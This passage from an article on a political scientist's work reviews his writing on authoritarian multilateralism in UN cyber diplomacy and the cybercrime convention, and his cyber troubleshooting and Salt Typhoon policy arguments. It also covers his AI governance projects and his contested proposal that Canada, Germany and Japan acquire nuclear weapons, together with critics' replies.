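Raymond and Sherman developed the idea in a full-length article, *Authoritarian multilateralism in the global cyber regime complex* (2023), which the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* shortlisted for its prize for the best article of 2024. In 2019 the term had meant using multilateral institutions for illiberal ends. In the article, as Sukumar and colleagues summarize it, the term involves changing the institutions themselves, as China and Russia exploit the institutions' procedural rules in ways that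 "nudge them away from liberal multilateralism".

The article's subtitle is "the double transformation of an international diplomatic practice", and Sukumar and colleagues describe two departures from the liberal version. Authoritarian multilateralism leaves more room for the privileges and special rights of great powers, which Raymond and Sherman think fell out of favor after 1945. It also rejects the liberal view of what states and global governance are for, including the protection of human rights. The first departure resembles the great power management in Raymond's 1815–1822 case. Together, the two departures partly answer Evers's complaint that Raymond did not explain how procedural rules change, since they show that skilled users can alter those rules from within.

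The point about great powers is harder to reconcile with what Russia and China ask for. A Russian proposal for an information security treaty, which the Council on Foreign Relations analyzed, calls for the sovereign equality of states. China makes equality part of "cyber sovereignty", its doctrine that each state should control the internet on its own territory. The OEWG also gave small states seats that the GGE had denied them. Raymond and Sherman could reply that a great power may call for equality while expecting privileges, as Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine suggest. The evidence for their claim would then have to come from how great powers act, because the public proposals count against it.

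Russia had won the argument over who should take part, but the new forum changed little at first. In 2021, the OEWG and the GGE produced what Sukumar and colleagues call "almost identical reports". That December, the General Assembly adopted a joint US–Russian resolution without a vote, with 55 co-sponsors, according to the Moscow-based PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*.

A second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025, and its procedure helped Russia and China mainly by letting them block things. Any state could veto the participation of a non-governmental group. More than 100 organizations and individuals protested in an open letter. The veto remained, but in 2022 the chair asked states to use it "judiciously" and to explain themselves if they wished. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported that Russia and a few allies, including Iran and Belarus, blocked a checklist for putting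 the existing norms into practice. Negotiators also dropped a draft paragraph on states' responsibility for proxies on their territory. *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda*, published in The Strategist, counts this as a gain for Beijing.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged the record of twenty years of cyber diplomacy "arguably unimpressive". Its greatest tangible achievement was helping poorer states build their cyber defenses and expertise, but the United States and Britain were cutting their budgets for this work.

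### The cybercrime convention

Russia's clearest success came in a separate negotiation on crime. On November 18, 2019, a UN committee voted 88 to 58, with 34 abstentions, to start work on a global cybercrime treaty. Russia had sponsored the resolution with China, Iran, Syria and others. Neither Russia nor China had joined the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, an existing cybercrime treaty.

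Raymond and Sherman warned in their 2019 commentary that the new treaty's real purpose was to help governments cooperate against dissidents. They also saw that the vote had forced the democracies to choose between joining the drafting, which would lend support to a process they had opposed, and leaving authoritarian governments to write the text.

The two attributed the vote partly to skillful Russian diplomacy. They also pointed to Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance, the absence of American leadership, and disinformation and ransomware, which had made an open internet look less attractive. Any of these could have moved votes, and the commentary gives no way to separate their effects from those of Russian diplomacy.

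The negotiations made it clearer what Russia and China wanted. In *Back to the territorial state*, Sukumar and Basu (2024) found that many of the two countries' proposals went well beyond crime. Some would have helped states thwart Western cyber operations and intelligence gathering. Others would have given governments more power over companies and activists, at home and abroad, and let governments obtain data across borders with few human rights safeguards. Negotiators rejected several proposals in early drafts, although Russia or China later reintroduced some. The sponsors got a treaty but had to accept other countries' terms for part of it.

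In October 2024, with a draft agreed, Raymond and Sherman published a second commentary, "Russia's UN Cyber Treaty is a Warning for the Future of the Internet", in *Binding Hook*. On December 24, the General Assembly adopted the convention, which commits its parties to share electronic evidence of "serious crimes", defined as offenses with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A government that punishes criticism that severely could therefore ask other parties for help gathering evidence against its critics, though they can invoke the convention's human rights provisions to refuse.

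The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on October 25, 2025, and 72 states signed, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Many were not authoritarian. Australia, which had voted against an earlier Russian resolution on the subject, signed on the first day, as did Austria, Belgium and Belarus, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Đại biểu Nhân dân, a Vietnamese newspaper, later put the total at 75.

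The UN Convention against Cybercrime enters into force 90 days after the 40th ratification. Viet Nam became the third state to ratify it in April 2026, according to Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. States can sign it until December 31, 2026, according to the UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office.

The convention could also cause trouble for Russia, its main sponsor. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* points out that a clause on settling disputes in court might let other states bring Russia before the International Court of Justice over cyber operations. However, states can opt out of the clause. Azerbaijan did so when it ratified the convention in April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and Russia could do the same.

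### What Russia and China want

Russia has pursued both the crime treaty and a binding treaty on information security at the UN, with many of the same allies, but only the crime treaty has succeeded. Most UN members opposed the information security treaty, according to Lawfare. They argued that existing law already applies, that a treaty would threaten free expression and that Russia and China would not obey it anyway. They also noted that governments had decades of experience with cybercrime law to build on.

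Raymond's theory can account for that last reason, because precedent is part of proper procedure, but the others concern the proposal's substance and distrust of its sponsor. Procedural skill seems to have helped Russia most when many governments already wanted something like what it proposed.

Daniëlle Flonk and Maria Debre reached conclusions close to Raymond and Sherman's in a 2025 article, which the Hitotsubashi Institute for Advanced Study summarized in *Hollow Multilateralism* (2026). They argued that autocracies use liberal language to empty established norms of their content. They too found that autocracies use procedure to shut out non-state actors.

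Others doubt that there is a single authoritarian project. Sukumar and Basu stress that China has large technology companies to protect and avoids cyber operations that would disrupt the global internet, while Russia has less to lose and takes more risks. Sukumar and colleagues add that Russia values almost any international forum that dilutes American leadership, even one whose decisions are not binding. *Spreading Cyber-Autocracy*, a study of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, concludes that scholars overstate both the unity of autocracies and their success in exporting rules.

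The uncommitted states matter as much as either camp. India, Brazil, South Africa and others side with different powers on different questions. Sukumar and colleagues suggest that many members backed both the GGE and the OEWG in 2018 to avoid offending anyone. If so, Russia got its forum partly because agreeing to it was easy. This explanation is compatible with Raymond and Sherman's account, which also calls such countries an important swing vote, but it gives less credit to Russian skill.

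Raymond asked what cyber disputes mean for the wider international system in a chapter on "cyber entanglement" and the stability of the rules-based global order. The chapter appeared in *Cyberspace and Instability*, edited by Chesney, Shires and Smeets (2023). All the book's contributors considered how instability in cyberspace interacts with instability elsewhere in world politics. The editors warned that stability is not a neutral goal, because an order that is stable for some can preserve inequalities that harm others. Many of the governments whose votes Russia has sought would recognize that complaint.

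## Policy proposals on cyber security, artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons

Raymond later turned one part of his "do no harm" proposal, the duty to repair damage quickly, into a separate policy. He called it the "responsibility to troubleshoot" in *Managing Decentralized Cyber Governance* (Raymond, 2016). It would require everyone able to help to join the repair in good faith when something threatens the internet's stability or the ability of its networks to work together.

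### The responsibility to troubleshoot

The duty is meant for a system that nobody runs, where a decision in one place can break something in another. Raymond supported bans on harmful conduct, and thought the rule against conquest had restrained states since 1945, but he expected bans to fall short online. Governments disagree about what is wrong, and some may regard stealing trade secrets for national firms as a service to the country. Campaigns for bans succeed most often when an act plainly injures innocent people, but many cyber attacks first hurt companies, in ways few voters could follow. Treaties bind only states, and it is often hard to prove who did what. Raymond thought a ban would probably be insufficient "even in a world of angels", because it does little about accidents.

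The duty would fall on states, international organizations, technology firms, large commercial users of the internet and relevant civil society groups. They would owe it to foreigners as much as to their own citizens or customers. Raymond's first argument for it was reciprocity, with each group helping others in return for the same treatment. His second was that all users belong to one worldwide club and owe something to its members. He expected reciprocity to persuade more people, because most feel closer to their own group than to humanity at large.

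The duty to help applies whether or not anyone intended the disruption, so repairs can begin before anyone has proved guilt. Raymond recommended that victims presume an accident, which makes retaliation less likely. If the party responsible then refuses to help, outsiders have some evidence that it wanted the damage. The main penalty is a loss of reputation, which does not require a court.

The YouTube outage of 2008 shows how this would work. Pakistan Telecom, under government orders to block the site, announced to other networks that it was the route to YouTube's addresses. Its carrier in Hong Kong passed the announcement on, and much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and never reached the site. Under Raymond's proposal, YouTube would report the outage and treat it as a mistake. Pakistan Telecom would have to withdraw the false route, and the carrier would have to stop repeating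 it, even though neither had meant any harm. Pakistan could still block YouTube at home, because the duty concerns only the damage to outsiders.

Engineers fixed the outage within hours without any such norm. The duty would add more where the people responsible lack the skill or the will to help. Training and outside experts can make up for a lack of skill. If those responsible are unwilling, the proposal's only remedies are criticism and whatever sanctions other states choose to impose.

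Raymond wanted to build on computer emergency response teams, the specialists who already handle cyber security incidents. An international forum has coordinated them since 1990, but it had few members in Africa or the Middle East. He proposed more teams, more training and a global clearinghouse that would take reports and connect victims with experts they could trust. He also wanted steadier funding, partly from governments. The encryption software with the "Heartbleed" flaw had been underfunded, and big technology firms agreed to pay for its development only after the flaw became public.

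The name echoes the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. Raymond's version authorizes only peaceful cooperation. People making repairs may see private data on other people's machines, so he added a "responsibility while troubleshooting" to protect privacy and civil liberties.

Under the UN experts' voluntary norms of 2015, states were already supposed to answer "appropriate requests" for help. Raymond objected that these norms covered only malicious acts against critical infrastructure, and that nobody had defined "appropriate". His own proposal is also vague. It does not specify how serious a disruption must be, or who must act first when several firms and governments could do so. He admitted that the division of responsibility was unclear and, as in his work with Smith,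 preferred to start with voluntary agreements.

### Salt Typhoon and persistent engagement

In the same article, Raymond warned that escalating retaliation could interrupt service for third parties. That danger became more topical in November 2024, after reports that a group called Salt Typhoon had broken into several of the largest American telecommunications companies. The US government blamed China. Lawfare quoted Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser, as saying that the intruders could locate millions of people and "record phone calls at will".

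Many American officials wanted to retaliate. The Pentagon had followed a doctrine of "persistent engagement" since 2018. Under it, US Cyber Command disrupts hostile activity at the source before it reaches American networks, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* explains. Supporters expect adversaries to show more restraint as the consequences grow. Mike Waltz, soon to become national security adviser, called for "higher costs and consequences" in remarks reported in NTD's *US Needs to Go on Cyber Offense, Says Waltz*. MalwareTech's *The US Needs A New Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025), which opposes more offensive operations, distinguishes people who want to do to China what China does to the United States from those who would go further and attack Chinese infrastructure as a deterrent.

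Raymond and Typhaine Joffe replied in March 2025 with *Defence, not more assertive cyber activity, is the right response*, published in The Strategist. They pointed out that the intruders had exploited old, unpatched equipment, that some systems lacked multi-factor authentication, and that the companies had failed to notice the intrusion for more than a year. They recommended binding security standards for telecommunications companies, more public research funding and more intelligence sharing among allies. They also wanted Congress to reconsider software firms' legal protection from liability for insecure products, at least in some critical sectors.

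Raymond and Joffe also argued that persistent engagement would promote the opposite of the norms its supporters intend. If the United States constantly breaks into foreign networks, China and onlookers may conclude that large intrusions are a normal part of competition. They conceded that such operations are unlikely to lead to war, and that American restraint would not change China's behavior soon.

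The second concession weakens the argument about norms. In his 2016 article, Raymond noted reports that hackers linked to the Chinese government were still breaking into American firms after China promised in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. That was before persistent engagement began, so the doctrine can't have started the problem, though it may have made it worse or harder to end.

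The case for better defense does not depend on norms, because fixing a known weakness helps regardless of what China believes. But it doesn't rule out offense, and Waltz wanted both. Lawfare praised an operation against Zservers, a company that hosted cybercriminals, as an example of hacking that complemented sanctions and asset seizures. The Council on Foreign Relations took a position closer to Raymond and Joffe's, arguing that cyber operations cannot substantially reduce China's campaigns and that neglecting defense in favor of them leaves the United States more exposed.

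The right policy may also depend on the threat. An article in War on the Rocks recommends defense and resilience against Salt Typhoon, which was espionage. It treats Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that prepared for possible attacks, as a different problem that needs different tools. Raymond and Joffe's argument is strongest for the espionage case they chose. They have since written a chapter on the unintended consequences of persistent engagement for a book that MIT Press scheduled for 2026.

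### Artificial intelligence

Raymond's work on AI is recent and mostly unpublished. On December 4, 2023, he and Roxana Radu of Oxford spoke in Geneva at an event on who will write the international rules for AI. The US mission in Geneva supported the event. The organizers' announcement, the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Beyond Code*, contrasts AI with the internet, where many kinds of actor had shared in governance, and describes the rules for AI as a patchwork that powerful actors are trying to shape in their own interests. This is the organizers' view, and Raymond's own remarks are not on record.

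Two days later Raymond spoke in Zurich on "regulatory statecraft", his and Jennifer Spindel's term for great powers' use of technology regulation to compete with one another. The two presented a paper on it at three conferences between 2022 and 2024. Raymond's University of Oklahoma vita from late 2025 lists a National Science Foundation grant application on the subject as in preparation, but does not include the paper among his works in progress.

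He has also worked on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. With Katerina Tsetsura, H. M. Murtuza and Joffe, he compared how the G7 countries and the European Union regulate harm from deepfakes during crises. By late 2025 a journal had asked for revisions to the paper, which was still unpublished. Raymond co-led a related project on detecting and combating deepfakes, funded by a $20,000 university grant in 2024–2025. A bid for $300,000 reached the final round but failed. He is on the senior staff of an Oklahoma center on creativity and authenticity in AI-made culture, for which the vita lists $500,000 from the National Endowment for the Humanities for 2025–2028.

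The vita lists no publication, talk or grant on AI safety or catastrophic risk from AI.

### Nuclear weapons for three allies

Raymond's most controversial proposal is that the United States should encourage Canada, Germany and Japan to build nuclear weapons, a policy he and Moritz Graefrath call selective proliferation. They made the case in "America's Allies Should Go Nuclear", published in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2025. Graefrath, a colleague at the University of Oklahoma, studies great power politics and the collapse of international orders, according to the university's *Graefrath Moritz* page. Vandenbroeck's *Selective Proliferation Will Strengthen the Global Order* reproduces the two scholars' argument.

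*Friendly Proliferation*, a 2026 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the general idea to strategists of the 1950s and to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, so their spread could be stabilizing. Graefrath and Raymond argued more narrowly that the effect depends on who gets the weapons.

They chose Germany because they think Europe cannot defend itself without German nuclear weapons. In their view, the British and French arsenals are not reassuring enough for American forces to leave safely. They chose Japan because it could help contain China. The sea already protects Japan, and China might believe a Japanese threat to retaliate more readily than an American promise to risk nuclear war on Japan's behalf. A nuclear arsenal would also let Japan respond to an attack without immediately drawing in the United States.

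The case for a Canadian arsenal is weaker. Graefrath and Raymond conceded that neither Russia nor China immediately threatens Canada's territory. They argued that nuclear weapons would free American forces for other tasks, show that Canada accepts its share of continental defense, and help it meet NATO's target of spending 5 percent of GDP on defense. Better conventional forces might also provide the first two benefits, and the third does not justify spending the money on nuclear weapons in particular.

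All three countries have stable governments, civilian control of the military and the industry to build a bomb. They also support the existing international rules, and Graefrath and Raymond used this to link the proposal to world order. They reasoned that Russia attacked Ukraine partly because gaps in the order's defenses made conquest look feasible, and that China might make a similar calculation. In their view, arming the three countries would shift military power towards states that defend the rule against conquest.

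The three would first have to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which they promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Graefrath and Raymond advised them to follow the treaty's withdrawal procedure, consult key allies beforehand and consider promising never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States would provide diplomatic support and advice on keeping the weapons under secure control. This advice reflects Raymond's theory of procedural rules, since it is based on the assumption that other states will object less to a drastic change made in the proper way.

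Even if the three withdrew properly, the American legal problem would remain. Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that Article I of the treaty forbids the United States to assist or encourage other states to acquire nuclear weapons. In *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, Dalton (2026) doubted that the system could survive such open hypocrisy from one of its main architects. Germany also renounced nuclear weapons in the 1990 treaty that settled its reunification. Graefrath and Raymond discussed neither obstacle, which is a serious failing in a proposal that relies on respect for procedure.

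### What rivals and neighbors would do

Jacobin's *The Return of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) replies directly to Graefrath and Raymond, objecting that they treated the United States as the only country able to make such choices. If the United States grants nuclear privileges, other nuclear powers will feel free to do the same. Dalton agreed, noting that Russia had already moved in that direction by stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus, and expected China and North Korea to enlarge their arsenals. With little time to decide in a crisis, a front-line ally might let commanders launch without fresh orders, and its enemies might plan to fire on the first warning of an attack.

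Raymond had made a similar objection eight months earlier, when he and Joffe warned that American hacking would lead other states to regard hacking as acceptable. Selective proliferation seems open to the same objection, since it could lead states to regard nuclear proliferation as acceptable. Graefrath and Raymond could answer that a looser norm would matter less for bombs because they are much harder to build and transfer than hacking tools, but they did not address the comparison.

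They addressed the fear that neighbors would follow, arguing that states usually seek the bomb because a nearby rival has it, as Pakistan did after India. They thought Mexico would not respond to a Canadian bomb, and Britain and France already have their own. Poland might settle for a share in an ally's weapons. South Korea might be tempted by a Japanese bomb, but they argued that its place in the American security system reduces its incentive and that it would be a safe owner anyway.

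Their account of rivalry has some historical support. In an earlier case against arming allies, the Federation of American Scientists described a chain of nuclear proliferation from the United States to the Soviet Union, then to Britain and France, China, India and finally Pakistan. Most of those states were responding to an adversary. But Dalton noted that Japan and South Korea are also old rivals, despite their shared ally, and asked why Poland would forgo nuclear weapons if Germany acquired them. According to a report Dalton cited, Poland's president said in February 2026 that the country should begin work on nuclear defenses.

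The reassurance about South Korea also conflicts with the rest of the argument. Graefrath and Raymond wanted Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons partly because American protection has become unreliable. If it is too unreliable for Japan, it is hard to see why it would be enough for South Korea, which shares a land border with a nuclear-armed enemy.

### The risks of getting there

A country needs years to build a nuclear arsenal, and its enemies may try to stop it with sabotage, sanctions or air strikes. Dalton thought the danger would ease only once the country had perhaps 100 weapons that could survive an attack. If the United States protected an ally during those years, it could be drawn into the war that the ally's weapons were supposed to spare it. Graefrath and Raymond proposed that the United States work with Britain and France to keep the UN Security Council from punishing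 the three allies. That could work because the United States, Britain and France all have vetoes, but a veto would not stop a cyber attack or a Chinese trade embargo.

Cost is another problem. Graefrath and Raymond presented a nuclear force as a practical way for Germany to reach the 5 percent target while its conventional buildup lags. Dalton replied that most nuclear states have also had to build up conventional forces, because nuclear threats do little to deter smaller attacks. Dalton quoted NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, who told Europeans in January 2026 that going it alone would cost them 10 percent of GDP.

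Graefrath and Raymond accepted that more arsenals would raise the chance of accidental war, but they judged the risk small and worth taking, noting that the superpowers got through the Cold War without a nuclear exchange. Jonathan Granoff and Steven Hendrix disagreed in *More Nuclear States Is Not a Recipe for Greater Security*, published in Foreign Policy In Focus, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis and false alarms in warning systems. They argued that the danger comes less from reckless leaders than from haste, bad information and human error, which also affect stable democracies. One Cold War without a nuclear exchange is weak evidence of how likely an exchange was. Neither side estimated how much three more arsenals would add to the risk, though the case for selective proliferation depends on the increase being small.

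Stable countries may not stay stable. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the United States helped Iran acquire nuclear technology before the 1979 revolution, and that South Korea, long a stable democracy, had fallen into a crisis in which it was unclear who controlled the army. Canada, Germany and Japan look safer than either country, but any nuclear weapons they built could remain after the governments that built them were gone.

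### Reception in 2026

The governments concerned have shown little interest. In February 2026 Canada's defence minister, David McGuinty, said the country had "absolutely no intention" of acquiring nuclear weapons, the Canadian Press reported in *Ottawa remains opposed to acquiring nuclear weapons, minister says* (2026). He was responding to a former head of the armed forces who did not want to rule them out. In April Canada defended the NPT at the treaty's review conference, calling it "load-bearing" in Global Affairs Canada's *11th Review Conference of the Parties* (2026). Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official who had once been open to allies acquiring nuclear weapons, said the United States would "strenuously oppose" it, referring particularly to Europe.

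Experts are divided on friendly proliferation. CSIS interviewed 42 American specialists and found 21 opposed to it, while 19 thought the outlook on it had become more favorable over the past five or ten years. Nuclear specialists were the most opposed. Scholars of grand strategy and of particular regions were more open to it, often because they doubted that the United States could keep protecting all its allies. The two groups rarely talked to each other. Graefrath and Raymond come from outside the nuclear field, which may help explain why they said more about the balance of power than about the dangerous years when a country is still building its weapons.

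They do not appear to have published a reply to their critics. *Foreign Affairs* published another article on the subject in June 2026, by Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press, which the Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026) summarizes. Lind and Press also think that America's promise to defend its allies with nuclear weapons is losing credibility. But they want the United States to reform its strategy, because they expect dangerous consequences if allies rush to build their own arsenals.
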